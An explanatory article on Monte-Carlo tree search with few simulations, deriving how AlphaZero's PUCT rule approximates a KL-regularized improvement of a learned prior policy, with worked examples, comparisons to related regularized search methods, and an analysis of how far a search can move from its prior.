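# Tree search with few simulations as regularized improvement of a learned policy

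## How a tree search uses a learned policy

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that plays chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero chooses its moves using a neural network, which has learned which moves tend to be good, and a tree search, which looks ahead from the current position. The search starts from the network's suggestions but can lead to a different move.

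A search that looks at only a few continuations may stay close to the policy it started from, but closeness alone does not establish that the search is as safe as that policy. This matters most when the network has learned by imitating people whose conduct one trusts. Looking ahead adds a pull towards continuations that score well, and some continuations score well by mistake. A short search would seem to add only a little of that pull, but its safety depends on what happens in the cases where it departs from the policy, which a measure of closeness does not capture.

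### The networks and the search loop

A policy gives a probability to each action available in a state. A policy network is a neural network that takes a state, such as a board position, and outputs these probabilities. The probabilities it gives before any search are called the prior. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) point out in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* that this term is unrelated to Bayesian statistics here. A value network takes the same state and outputs one number, an estimate of how well things will go from there. In a board game, this number can be read as the expected result on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. In AlphaZero, the two networks share their parameters, so in practice they are one network with two outputs.

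The search builds a tree in which the nodes are states and the edges are actions. For every edge the program stores the prior probability of the action, the number of times the search has taken it, and the mean of the values that came back. At the start the tree holds only the root, which is the current state. The program then runs a fixed number of simulations, each of them one pass from the root to a new leaf and back:

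1. Selection. At the root the program takes the action with the highest score under a fixed rule, and it does the same at each node it reaches, until it takes an action that leads out of the stored tree.
2. Expansion. It adds the state at the end of that action as a new node. AlphaZero works out this state from the rules of the game. MuZero, a later DeepMind program that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced, predicts an internal stand-in for the state with a learned model. The policy network then supplies a prior for the actions at the new node.
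3. Evaluation. The value network estimates the value $v$ of the new state. Older programs played the game out to the end from this point and used the result; AlphaZero does without such a rollout, as Silver and Barreto (2022), in *Simulation-based search*, explain.
4. Backup. The program walks back to the root and updates every edge on the path.

For an edge with count $n$ and mean value $Q$, the backup is a running average:

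$$Q \leftarrow \frac{nQ + v}{n+1}, \qquad n \leftarrow n+1$$

If an edge has a mean value of 0.5 after three visits and the fourth visit returns 0.9, the mean rises to 0.6. In a two-player game, the program evaluates each position from the perspective of the player to move. In tasks with intermediate rewards, MuZero adds those rewards to the value estimate and discounts the later ones.

Each simulation requires roughly one call to the network, which makes simulations slow. In chess, AlphaZero evaluated about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish, the conventional engine it played against, evaluated 70 million. At AlphaZero's speed, the search must skip most continuations, and the prior strongly influences which ones.

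### The PUCT rule

The scoring rule in the selection step goes by the name PUCT. Leaving out the state, which is the same throughout, the score that Grill and colleagues give for an action is

$$\text{score}(a) \;=\; Q(a) \;+\; \frac{c\,\sqrt{N}\;\pi_\theta(a)}{1+n(a)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the prior probability of action $a$, $n(a)$ is its visit count at this node, and $N$ is the sum of these counts over all actions. The first term is larger for actions that have done well so far. The second is an exploration bonus, which is proportional to the prior, shrinks as the action is visited, and grows slowly as other actions are visited. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the bonus relative to the value.

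Suppose $c$ is 1.25 and the node has had 16 visits. An action with prior 0.4, nine visits and a mean value of 0.55 gets a bonus of 0.20, for a total score of 0.75. An action with prior 0.1 and no visits gets a bonus of 0.50, but it has no mean value to add. AlphaZero and MuZero assign untried actions a value of zero, the bottom of the scale, so its total is 0.50 and the search selects the first action again. This convention matters for small searches because, until an action has been visited, its prior is the only evidence in its favor.

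MuZero replaces the constant $c$ with a quantity that rises with $N$, but only from 1.25 at the start to about 1.29 after 800 visits. Treating it as a constant, as Grill and colleagues do, makes almost no difference at these sizes. A more important complication is that AlphaZero adds random noise to the prior at the root during training, so that it does not always examine the same moves. Some of the difference between the search's policy and the network's therefore comes from the noise.

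The PUCT rule comes from work on the multi-armed bandit, the problem of choosing repeatedly among options ("arms") with unknown payoffs. Rosin (2011), in *Multi-armed bandits with episode context*, added a predictor that assigns each arm a weight before the first trial. In an earlier version under the same title, Rosin (2009) took computer Go as his motivating case and sought an algorithm that works even with fewer trials than arms. His rule subtracts a penalty inversely proportional to an arm's weight, whereas PUCT adds a bonus proportional to it, so his guarantee does not directly apply to PUCT. Even if it did, it would not help much with so few simulations. He bounds the total shortfall against the best arm by $17\sqrt{n \log n}/M_*$, where $n$ is the number of trials and $M_*$ is the weight of the best arm. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the shortfall cannot exceed $n$, and the bound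 drops below $n$ only after some 2,200 trials even when $M_*$ is close to 1. (Rosin says that the constant is loose.) DeepMind's AlphaGo used a deep policy network as the predictor. As *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts, AlphaGo learned at first from databases of games, AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play, and AlphaZero then played three games with one architecture. MuZero kept the search but did not need to be given the rules of the game.

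### From visit counts to a move

When the simulations run out, the program picks its move by visit counts and not directly by the mean values. The values have already had their influence, because they steered the visits. The probability of playing action $a$ from the root is

$$p(a) = \frac{n(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b n(b)^{1/T}}$$

where $T$ is a temperature. At $T = 1$ each action's probability is its share of the visits. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences. If two actions have 40 and 10 visits, the leader gets 80% at $T = 1$, about 94% at $T = 0.5$ and 99.6% at $T = 0.25$. Schrittwieser and colleagues used exactly these three temperatures in Atari training, one after the other, so that play became greedier as the network improved. A claim that the visit counts stay close to the prior is therefore a claim about $T = 1$. The move the program actually plays at a low temperature can be a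 good deal further away.

To avoid dividing by zero, Grill and colleagues add one extra count for every action when they define the visit distribution, $(1 + n(a))/(|A| + N)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The acting rule above has no extra counts. The difference is negligible with 800 visits and two actions, but with 2 visits and hundreds of actions, the extra counts far outnumber the real ones.

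During training, the program also adjusts the policy network to predict the visit shares. The next search then starts from a prior that already contains part of the last search's result, and over many rounds the prior can move far from where it began. A search that stays close to its own fixed prior therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy stays close to the original one over a whole training run.

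### What counts as few simulations

A search has few simulations when the number of simulations, $N$, is smaller than the number of actions, $|A|$, or of the same order. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games, and in one experiment they trained it on Ms. Pacman with only 6. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) redesigns the search for small budgets and uses as few as 2 simulations.

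| Setting | Actions | Simulations per move | Simulations per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19x19 Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues | 362 | 800 | 2.2 |
| 19x19 Go, Danihelka and colleagues | 362 | 400 | 1.1 |
| 9x9 Go, Danihelka and colleagues | 82 | 2 to 200 | 0.02 to 2.4 |
| Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues | up to 18 | 50 | 2.8 or more |
| Ms. Pacman, Schrittwieser and colleagues | 8 | 6 (in training) | 0.75 |
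| Ms. Pacman, Danihelka and colleagues | 18 | 2 to 50 | 0.1 to 2.8 |

(The action counts for Go are for an empty board: one for each point, plus the pass.)

On an empty Go board, eight hundred simulations come to about two per legal move, so even at the root $N$ is of the same order as $|A|$. Further down the tree, $N$ counts only the simulations that passed through a given node, so most nodes in any of these searches have few simulations even when the root has many.

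Several of the smallest budgets in the table apply to training only. The MuZero networks that Schrittwieser and colleagues trained on Ms. Pacman with 6 simulations used 50 when tested, and the 9x9 Go agents used 800 in their test games. In the Ms. Pacman runs of Danihelka and colleagues, however, the agents acted with 2 simulations. With a single simulation, the smallest budget, MuZero chooses moves from the policy network alone. A slightly larger search could stay close to this prior without playing better than it.

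### Distance from the prior, and its price

To say how far the searched policy has moved from the prior one needs a measure. The common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same actions it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so "the KL from the prior" can refer to two different quantities. The prior-to-policy KL, KL(prior ‖ policy), weights the log ratios by the prior and becomes large when the policy gives very little probability to actions that are likely under the prior. The policy-to-prior KL, KL(policy ‖ prior), is the form usually used in fine-tuning language models. It weights the log ratios by the new policy and becomes large when the policy gives high probability to actions that are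 unlikely under the prior.

If the prior gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a policy that splits evenly between them has a prior-to-policy KL of 0.37 and a policy-to-prior KL of 0.51 (with natural logarithms). A policy that never takes the second action has a policy-to-prior KL of only 0.11, but its prior-to-policy KL is infinite because the sum contains the logarithm of 0.1/0.

An algorithm's name doesn't reliably show which direction of the KL divergence it uses. Grill and colleagues list trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a well-known training method, among those that penalize the policy-to-prior KL, while Danihelka and colleagues use the label TRPO for the prior-to-policy KL. The order of the arguments shows which direction is meant in each case.

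A divergence becomes useful for choosing actions once it has a price. Regularized policy optimization is the problem of finding the policy $y$ that maximizes expected value minus a penalty for leaving a reference policy:

$$\max_y \; \sum_a y(a)\, Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \, D(y, \pi_\theta)$$

Here the prior $\pi_\theta$ is the reference, $D$ is a divergence in one direction or the other, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much a departure from the prior must raise the estimated value to be worthwhile. Without the penalty, the solution puts all probability on the action with the highest estimated value, while a very heavy penalty keeps it at the prior. Grill and colleagues allow any convex penalty, including one that only rewards spreading probability over many actions and has no reference policy. Their main result is that AlphaZero's visit counts approximate the solution of one such problem, with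 the prior-to-policy KL as the penalty and a weight that shrinks as the search gets longer.

For example, a state might have two moves, a usual one with a prior of 0.99 and an estimated value of 0.5, and a rare one with a prior of 0.01 and an estimated value of 0.6. Following the prior yields an expected value of 0.501, while always playing the rare move yields 0.6. The search can therefore gain up to about 0.1, but only by making the rare move common. If the estimates are right, the prior gives too little probability to the better move. But the estimates may be wrong, because a network trained on play like the prior's has seen few of the states that follow the rare move. In that case the apparent gain is an error, and the low prior was more reliable than the value estimate. The search has the same four numbers in both cases, and the choice of $D$ and $\lambda$ determines where the rare move's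 probability falls between 0.01 and 1.

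## Why visit counts approximate a regularized optimum

PUCT has no explicit penalty for moving away from the prior, but *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* derives both the divergence $D$ and the weight $\lambda$ of such a penalty from PUCT's selection rule. Part of the result is exact and holds for every selection the search makes. The claim that the overall visit counts end up near the optimum is weaker, because its proof uses an assumption that real searches don't satisfy.

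### PUCT as a value plus a weighted ratio

Write $n_a$ and $q_a$ for the visit count and mean value of action $a$, and $\hat\pi(a) = (1+n_a)/(|A|+N)$ for its visit share with the extra count included. Then $1+n_a$ equals $(|A|+N)\,\hat\pi(a)$, and substituting this into the exploration bonus gives

$$c\,\pi_\theta(a)\,\frac{\sqrt N}{1+n_a} \;=\; \lambda_N\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\hat\pi(a)}, \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt N}{|A|+N}$$

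So, in this notation, PUCT selects the action with the largest $q_a + \lambda_N\,\pi_\theta(a)/\hat\pi(a)$. The bonus is $\lambda_N$ times the ratio of the action's prior probability to its visit share, so it exceeds $\lambda_N$ exactly when the visit share is below the prior probability.

For a node with four actions and 16 visits, and with $c = 1.25$, the weight $\lambda_N$ is 1.25 × 4 / 20 = 0.25.

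| Action | Prior | Visits | Mean value | Visit share, with extra counts | PUCT score | Regularized optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 9 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.567 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.245 |
| C | 0.2 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.153 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.034 |

The search visits A next because it has the highest score. A is also the only action whose visit share is below the optimum in the last column, which is not a coincidence.

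### The optimum in closed form

The last column solves a regularized policy optimization problem with the prior-to-policy KL as its penalty:

$$\bar\pi = \arg\max_y \left[\, \sum_a q_a\, y(a) \;-\; \lambda_N\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, y) \right]$$

The maximum is taken over all probability distributions $y$ on the actions. The penalty depends on $y$ only through a weighted sum of the logarithms of the entries of $y$. The logarithm is strictly concave, so if every action has a positive prior, the problem has exactly one solution.

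To find it, introduce a Lagrange multiplier $\alpha$ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each $y(a)$ to zero:

$$q_a + \lambda_N\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\bar\pi(a)} = \alpha \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \bar\pi(a) = \lambda_N\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\alpha - q_a}$$

An action's probability under the optimum is proportional to its prior and grows as its value approaches $\alpha$ from below. If the penalty were the KL divergence from the policy to the prior, the solution would instead be a softmax, proportional to $\pi_\theta(a)\exp(q_a/\lambda_N)$.

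The constant $\alpha$ has no formula of its own, but it is easy to compute. It must exceed every $q_a$, since otherwise some probability would be negative, and above the largest $q_a$ the sum of the probabilities falls steadily as $\alpha$ rises. Grill and colleagues give two limits for it:

- $\alpha$ is at least the largest value of $q_a + \lambda_N \pi_\theta(a)$, because below that point some action would have a probability above one.
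- $\alpha$ is at most $\max_a q_a + \lambda_N$, because there every denominator is at least $\lambda_N$, so the probabilities sum to at most one.

Bisection then finds the value at which the probabilities sum to one. Each step tests the midpoint of the interval and keeps the upper half if the probabilities sum to more than one, or the lower half if they sum to less. In the example, the limits are 0.65 and 0.80, and ten halvings narrow the interval to less than 0.0002. The value is about 0.726.

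The left side of the first equation above is the PUCT score, with the optimum in place of the visit distribution. At the optimum, every action therefore has the same score, $\alpha$. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, interpret the whole result this way, describing the optimum as essentially the policy that forces all the scores to be equal. PUCT always visits the action with the highest score, and each visit tends to lower that score by shrinking the bonus, so the scores move closer together.

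Their example uses two slot machines that pay +1 or −1, with win probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Starting from a uniform prior, the two scores approach each other over 200 simulations. The search keeps visiting the worse machine, but that machine's share of the visits shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. The closed form explains this rate. The mean payoffs are 0.2 and −0.2, so in a long search $\alpha$ is close to 0.2, and the worse machine's probability is close to $0.5\,\lambda_N/0.4$.

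Frankston and Howard drop the extra counts and use $C/\sqrt N$ as the weight, where $C$ is their name for $c$. The difference is negligible in a long search, but when $N$ equals $|A|$ their weight is twice as large as Grill's, so the regularized optimum of a small search depends on the definition. They also find the normalizing constant with Newton's method, starting from the lower limit, where the shape of the function guarantees convergence.

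### Why each visit goes to an action below its optimum

Grill and colleagues link PUCT to the optimum through two propositions. Proposition 1 is about slopes. Write $F$ for the objective in the maximization above, evaluate it at the visit distribution $\hat\pi$, and treat the counts as if they could vary continuously. PUCT then selects the action whose count has the largest partial derivative:

$$a^\star = \arg\max_a \frac{\partial F(\hat\pi)}{\partial n_a}$$

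Raising $n_a$ has two effects on $\hat\pi$. It increases the numerator of $a$'s own share, and it increases the denominator of every share. The change in the denominator affects $F$ by the same amount whichever action gets the visit, so it cannot alter the ranking. What remains is

$$\frac{1}{|A|+N}\left(q_a + \lambda_N\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\hat\pi(a)}\right)$$

which is the PUCT score divided by a number common to all actions. The action with the largest score is therefore the one with the steepest slope.

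The notation can mislead, because a visit raises both $n_a$ and $N$. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, states that the derivative stands for the change when both rise together, but the proof holds $\lambda_N$ and the values fixed. The conference slides *MCTS as Regularized Policy Optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) present the selection as a gradient ascent step, although the search can only move in whole visits. Each visit shifts $\hat\pi$ a fraction $1/(|A|+N+1)$ of the way towards putting all probability on the chosen action. Early in a search this step is large, so the slope at its start is a poor guide to where it ends.

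In the example, with the weight and the values held fixed, one more visit to A raises the objective by about 0.0016, while a visit to B would lower it by about 0.0004. Once $\hat\pi$ is very close to the optimum, though, any whole visit overshoots it.

Proposition 2 says that the selected action's visit share is never above its optimal probability:

$$\hat\pi(a^\star) \le \bar\pi(a^\star)$$

The proof starts by subtracting $\alpha$ from every score. This leaves the ranking unchanged, and since $\alpha$ equals $q_a + \lambda_N\pi_\theta(a)/\bar\pi(a)$ for every action, the values cancel:

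$$\text{score}(a) - \alpha \;=\; \lambda_N\,\pi_\theta(a)\left(\frac{1}{\hat\pi(a)} - \frac{1}{\bar\pi(a)}\right)$$

The right side is positive exactly when $a$ has fewer visits than the optimum would give it. The visit shares and the optimal shares both sum to one, so at least one action has a visit share at or below its optimum, and for that action the right side is zero or more. The selected action has the largest right side, so its right side is also zero or more, and its visit share is also at or below its optimum.

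In the table, only A scores above 0.726. PUCT never visits an action that already has too many visits. The proposition does not imply that PUCT picks the action furthest below its optimum, because the formula takes the difference between reciprocals and multiplies it by the prior.

Both propositions are exact for any $N$ of at least one, however small, and for any values, right or wrong.

### The tracking bound and its assumption

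Proposition 2 is enough to bound the distance between the visit distribution and a target that stays put. If $\bar\pi$ is constant during the search, Grill and colleagues show that for every action

$$|\hat\pi(a) - \bar\pi(a)| \;\le\; \frac{|A|-1}{|A|+N}$$

The proof first shows by induction that after $N$ visits no action's share exceeds its target by more than $1/(|A|+N)$. With no visits, every share is $1/|A|$, so the claim holds. When a visit goes to some other action, an action's share shrinks by the factor $(|A|+N)/(|A|+N+1)$, which is just enough to bring any excess within the new limit. The action that does get the visit was at or below its target beforehand, so a single extra count can put it at most $1/(|A|+N+1)$ above. (The published proof starts the induction at the first visit, with a remark that does not establish that case. Starting from zero visits repairs it.)

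An action can be at most one count above its target. Since all shares sum to one, an action can fall short of its target only by as much as the other $|A|-1$ actions together exceed theirs, which is at most $|A|-1$ counts. This gives the bound, and it means that in a node with many actions, one of them can be far below its target. No rule could improve on the $1/N$ rate in general, because visit shares are fractions with a fixed denominator and a target can lie halfway between two adjacent fractions.

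The assumption of a constant target is strong. Even if the search had exact action values from the start, $\lambda_N$ would change with every visit (it grows until $N$ reaches $|A|$ and shrinks after that), and the optimum would change with it unless all the values were equal. The equation for $\alpha$ shows that this is the only exception. If the same distribution solves the problem for two different weights, subtracting one equation from the other shows that $\pi_\theta(a)/\bar\pi(a)$ is the same for every action, so the optimum equals the prior and all the values are equal. The bound therefore applies strictly only when the search's value estimates are the same for every action.

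This matters less in long searches, because the weight changes slowly, the mean values settle, and the counts have time to approach the target. In short searches, a single visit can change the target sharply. Suppose the mean values of A, B and C in the example stay fixed. PUCT first tries D on visit 32, once its bonus has grown large enough. Just before that visit, the optimum gives D a probability of 0.03. If the value network assigns the new position a value of 0.9, the optimum for D jumps to 0.61, while its visit share with the extra counts is 2/36, or about 0.06. The gap of 0.55 is much larger than the bound for a fixed target, which would have been 3/36, or about 0.08.

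Grill and colleagues list this lag among the weaknesses of visit counts because the search may need many more simulations after finding a promising leaf before the counts reflect it, whereas the optimum changes at once. The lag is a weakness if the 0.9 estimate is right, but it keeps the search closer to the prior if the network has misjudged an unfamiliar position. In that case, the exact optimum would put more than half its probability on the misjudged move after one evaluation.

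### One node at a time

All of this concerns a single node. Each node has its own prior, values and $N$, and therefore its own optimum. The values at a node come from the nodes below it, where the search is still changing how it distributes visits among actions.

That dependence is a known difficulty in the theory of tree search. Kocsis and Szepesvári, who introduced the older UCT rule in 2006, claimed that regret, the shortfall against always choosing the best action, concentrates exponentially. According to *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025), this holds only for the leaf layer, because the proof assumes that payoffs are independent draws from an unchanging distribution. Further up, an action's payoffs depend on which continuations the search is currently selecting, and early payoffs come from a less informed search than late ones. The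 mean value $q_a$ averages over all of them. As a result, Grill and colleagues note, the root's value estimates slightly understate what the final policy would achieve, since the child nodes have had fewer simulations.

A small game from Frankston and Howard shows how much the value of a move depends on the policy at later choices. Going left from the start ends the game with a reward of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, between rewards of −3 and 2. The prior is uniform. If the second choice follows the prior, going right is worth −0.5 on average, and the optimum at the start favours going left. If the optimum at the second choice is computed first, it puts 99.6% probability on the reward of 2. Going right is then worth about 1.98, and the optimum at the start goes right with 98.4% probability. Both cases use the same closed form at the start, but with different values for going right.

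Frankston and Howard build this into an algorithm, RMCTS, which computes the optimum at every node from the leaves up to the root. RMCTS divides each node's simulations among its children in proportion to the prior rather than adaptively, so it can send all positions at the same depth to the network in one batch. On Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello, they report that it often runs more than 40 times faster than the standard search from a single position and about three times faster on large batches, and that networks trained with it match the quality of the standard ones in roughly a third of the training time. However, an action that receives no simulations gets probability zero, whereas the penalty in Grill's objective keeps the probability of every action with a positive prior above zero. In small searches, then, RMCTS optimizes only over the actions it sampled.

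*Regulation Zero 2* (2026) extends the analysis to two linked choices in a search for air traffic restrictions. The search picks a congestion hotspot and then a proposal for regulating it, and the derivation gives the two stages KL penalties in opposite directions. The derivation covers this nested decision but does not provide an objective for a whole tree whose values change.

Even an exact solution at every node would be optimal only according to the search's own value estimates. Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026) note in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* that increasing the search objective under approximate values does not by itself guarantee a higher true value.

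### Other bonuses, other penalties

The argument does not depend on anything special about the KL divergence. Grill and colleagues prove it for every f-divergence, a family of distances that one gets by choosing a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$ and setting

$$D_f(y, \pi_\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, f\!\left(\frac{y(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}\right)$$

The matching rule selects the action with the largest $q_a - \lambda f'\big(\hat\pi(a)/\pi_\theta(a)\big)$. The proof of Proposition 2 relies only on the fact that the derivative $f'$ never decreases, which holds because $f$ is convex.

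| $f(x)$ | Penalty | Bonus added to the value |
|---|---|---|
| $-\log x$ | prior-to-policy KL | $c\,\pi_\theta(a)\sqrt N/(1+n_a)$, which is PUCT |
| $2-2\sqrt x$ | $2-2\sum_a\sqrt{y(a)\,\pi_\theta(a)}$, a Hellinger-type distance | $c\sqrt{\pi_\theta(a)\log N/(1+n_a)}$, which is UCT with a prior |
| $x\log x$ | policy-to-prior KL | $(c/\sqrt N)\,\log\big(\pi_\theta(a)/(1+n_a)\big)$ |

The original UCT formula has no prior. Grill and colleagues add one inside the square root, and with a uniform prior their formula reduces to the original up to a constant factor. The measure of closeness to the prior depends on the choice of bonus, so two searches can both "stay close to the prior" under different measures.

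*Convex Regularization in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2020) puts the penalty into the search directly instead of recovering it from a bonus. It replaces the average in the backup step with the maximum of a regularized objective, and samples actions from the corresponding optimum mixed with some uniform exploration. The version with relative entropy (KL divergence), called RENTS, penalizes the policy-to-prior KL, so its optimum is a softmax weighted by the prior. The paper proves that the root's value estimate converges exponentially fast, compared with a polynomial rate for UCT, but it converges to the value of the regularized problem. If the weight on the penalty is a fixed temperature $\tau$, that value can remain below the best action's true value by as much as $\tau\log(1/p)$ at a single node, where $p$ is the best action's prior, no matter how long the search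 runs. PUCT avoids this permanent gap because its penalty weight goes to zero.

On 22 Atari games with 512 simulations per search, RENTS had the highest score, or one statistically indistinguishable from it, in 16 games, and the PUCT baseline did in 6. TENTS, a variant whose penalty can give poor actions exactly zero probability, reached that level in all 22. The comparison was uneven because Dam and colleagues tuned each regularized method's temperature separately for every game but kept PUCT's exploration constant at 0.1. The results show that explicit penalties can work well in tree search, but they give little evidence about which penalty is best.

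A follow-up, *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), places these methods in a family with one adjustable parameter. Setting it to 1 gives MENTS, an entropy-based method, and setting it to 2 gives TENTS. In artificial trees, raising the parameter as far as 16 reduced the error of the root's value estimate. The effect on regret varied with the depth and width of the tree, and no single setting was best.

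### Running the derivation backwards

Grill and colleagues begin with a rule that already contains a prior and find its penalty. Weichart reverses the direction and calls the method Inverse-RPO, after regularized policy optimization. It starts from a bandit rule without a prior and produces one with a prior, in four steps:

1. Write the exploration bonus as a factor that depends only on $N$, times a decreasing function $h$ of the visit share $\hat\pi(a)$. For UCT, $h(x)$ is $1/\sqrt x$.
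2. Find a convex function $f$ whose derivative is $-h$. For UCT this is $2-2\sqrt x$. The sum of $f(y(a))$ over all actions is then a penalty without a prior.
3. Turn that sum into the f-divergence between $y$ and the prior.
4. Differentiate the new objective with respect to the visit counts. In the resulting bonus, $h(\hat\pi(a)/\pi_\theta(a))$ replaces $h(\hat\pi(a))$.

For UCT, the procedure reproduces the rule with the prior inside the square root. Weichart then applies it to UCB-V, a bandit rule that explores an action more when its observed payoffs vary more. With $\hat\sigma_a$ as the standard deviation of the values the search has seen for action $a$, the new rule, UCT-V-P, adds the bonus

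$$c_1\,\hat\sigma_a\sqrt{\pi_\theta(a)\,\frac{\log N}{1+n_a}} \;+\; c_2\,\pi_\theta(a)\,\frac{\log N}{1+n_a}$$

A companion rule, PUCT-V, has $c_1\,\pi_\theta(a)\,\hat\sigma_a\sqrt N/(1+n_a)$ as its first term, by analogy with PUCT.

In two-armed bandits with 400,000 pulls, and in artificial trees with 1,000 simulations per search, both new rules had lower regret than their counterparts without the variance. In the trees with an uninformative prior, the advantage grew with depth and width. Weichart also trained agents with 64 simulations per move on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and tested the policy networks without search. UCT-V-P consistently beat UCT with a prior. PUCT-V beat PUCT on the two games with random elements, Asterix and Seaquest, and did about as well on the deterministic ones. On Animal Shogi, a small deterministic board game, agents trained with PUCT-V won 75%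 of their games against a fixed baseline, and those trained with PUCT won 55%. Agents trained with UCT-V-P won 71%, and those trained with UCT and a prior won 52%. Each percentage is an average over three training runs, and the PUCT-V runs ranged from 60% to 86%.

These results support using the variance and show that the procedure can produce rules that work. They don't show how much the derivation contributed, because Weichart did not compare the new rules with a version of UCB-V that adds the prior ad hoc.

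The variance also changes which distribution the penalty favours. The first penalty in PUCT-V is a prior-to-policy KL with each action's term multiplied by $\hat\sigma_a$. Minimizing it alone gives a distribution proportional to $\hat\sigma_a\,\pi_\theta(a)$, which equals the prior only if $\hat\sigma_a$ is the same for every action. The rule's other term still favours the prior, but PUCT-V as a whole favours actions with uncertain outcomes more than the prior does.

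### A justification after the fact

PUCT was not designed to solve this problem. Grill and colleagues describe it as handcrafted, independently of research on policy optimization, though their slides add that it generalized well to games other than Go. Weichart calls their result a justification in hindsight and observes that no complete proof connecting PUCT to the bandit rule behind it ever appeared. One may suspect that a theorist could find an objective for any formula that works.

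Steps 1 and 2 of Inverse-RPO show that any bonus that factors into a function of $N$ and a decreasing function of the visit share is the slope of some concave objective. The fact that PUCT has an objective is therefore weak evidence that it is a good rule. The derivation also does not explain the weight, because both propositions hold unchanged if any other positive function of $N$ replaces $\sqrt N$ in the PUCT formula. Grill and colleagues take the $\sqrt N$ factor from AlphaZero and say only that similar choices in the bandit literature may justify it.

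The form of the penalty depends on how the prior enters the bonus. In PUCT, the penalty is zero only at the prior, whether or not AlphaZero's designers intended this. If they had used the square root of the prior in the bonus and changed nothing else, the same algebra would have produced a penalty that is smallest at a distribution proportional to $\sqrt{\pi_\theta(a)}$, which is flatter than the prior.

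The result has also proved useful beyond what it was fitted to. Grill and colleagues replaced the visit counts with the exact optimum and got better play from small searches. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) uses the closed form when a search can consider only a sample of the possible actions. In this form, each action's probability is its prior times a factor that depends only on its own value and a constant shared by all actions, so the search can correct for the sampling by adjusting the prior. Oren and colleagues run parallel copies of the search and sample from the regularized optimum, using the softmax form that corresponds to the policy-to-prior KL. Sampling spreads the copies out, while PUCT would send them all down the same path because it is deterministic.

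*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) made the same choice when it replaced MuZero's visit-count training targets, which degenerate at low visit counts, with a softmax of the search values. The paper chose this form of regularization because it was easy to implement, and says that others would probably work too. If so, success with one regularized search is poor evidence for the particular KL in PUCT.

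How far a small search departs from its prior doesn't depend on the history of the PUCT formula. Proposition 2 holds for PUCT whether or not anyone intended it, so the regularized optimum describes where the search is heading at each moment. However, a bound for a fixed target gives little guidance on how close the visit counts get to that optimum in a search of 5 or 50 simulations.

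## What the KL penalty permits and forbids

Two KL-regularized searches can treat an unlikely action very differently, depending on the direction of the KL. PUCT's penalty, the prior-to-policy KL, stops the search from abandoning actions that are likely under the prior, but does little to stop an action with almost no prior probability from becoming the most likely one. The policy-to-prior KL limits the factor by which any action's probability can increase. Both facts follow by elementary algebra from the closed forms of the two optimal policies.

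### A floor under every action

The regularized optimum for PUCT is $\bar\pi(a) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(a)/(\alpha - q_a)$, where $\lambda$ is short for $\lambda_N$. Let $R$ be the range of the values at the node, the largest minus the smallest. The upper limit on $\alpha$ is $\max_b q_b + \lambda$, so

$$\alpha - q_a \;\le\; \lambda + \max_b q_b - q_a \;\le\; \lambda + R \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \frac{\bar\pi(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)} = \frac{\lambda}{\alpha - q_a} \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + R}$$

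Every action keeps at least a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+R)$ of its prior probability, however low its estimated value is, where $R$ is the span of the values. With $\lambda = 0.05$, this fraction is one third if the values span 0.1, and 1/21, or about 5%, if they span the whole scale from 0 to 1. No better bound in terms of $\lambda$ and $R$ is possible, because when the best action already has nearly all of the prior, $\alpha$ is close to its upper limit and the worst action keeps almost exactly this fraction.

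The floor also bounds the penalty. The prior-to-policy KL is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(a)/\bar\pi(a))$ under the prior. This log ratio is at most $\log(1 + R/\lambda)$ for every action, so the KL is too. The PUCT optimum is therefore never very far from the prior by this divergence.

### No useful cap

The lower limit on $\alpha$ gives a bound in the other direction. Since $\alpha \ge q_a + \lambda\,\pi_\theta(a)$ for every action,

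$$\frac{\bar\pi(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)} = \frac{\lambda}{\alpha - q_a} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\pi_\theta(a)}$$

This only means that no probability exceeds one. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), a paper on training language models on human preferences, gives 0 to 1/prior as the range of ratios that any policy can attain.

A real cap does exist when the values are close together. Let $\bar q$ be the average value under the prior. Because $1/x$ is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

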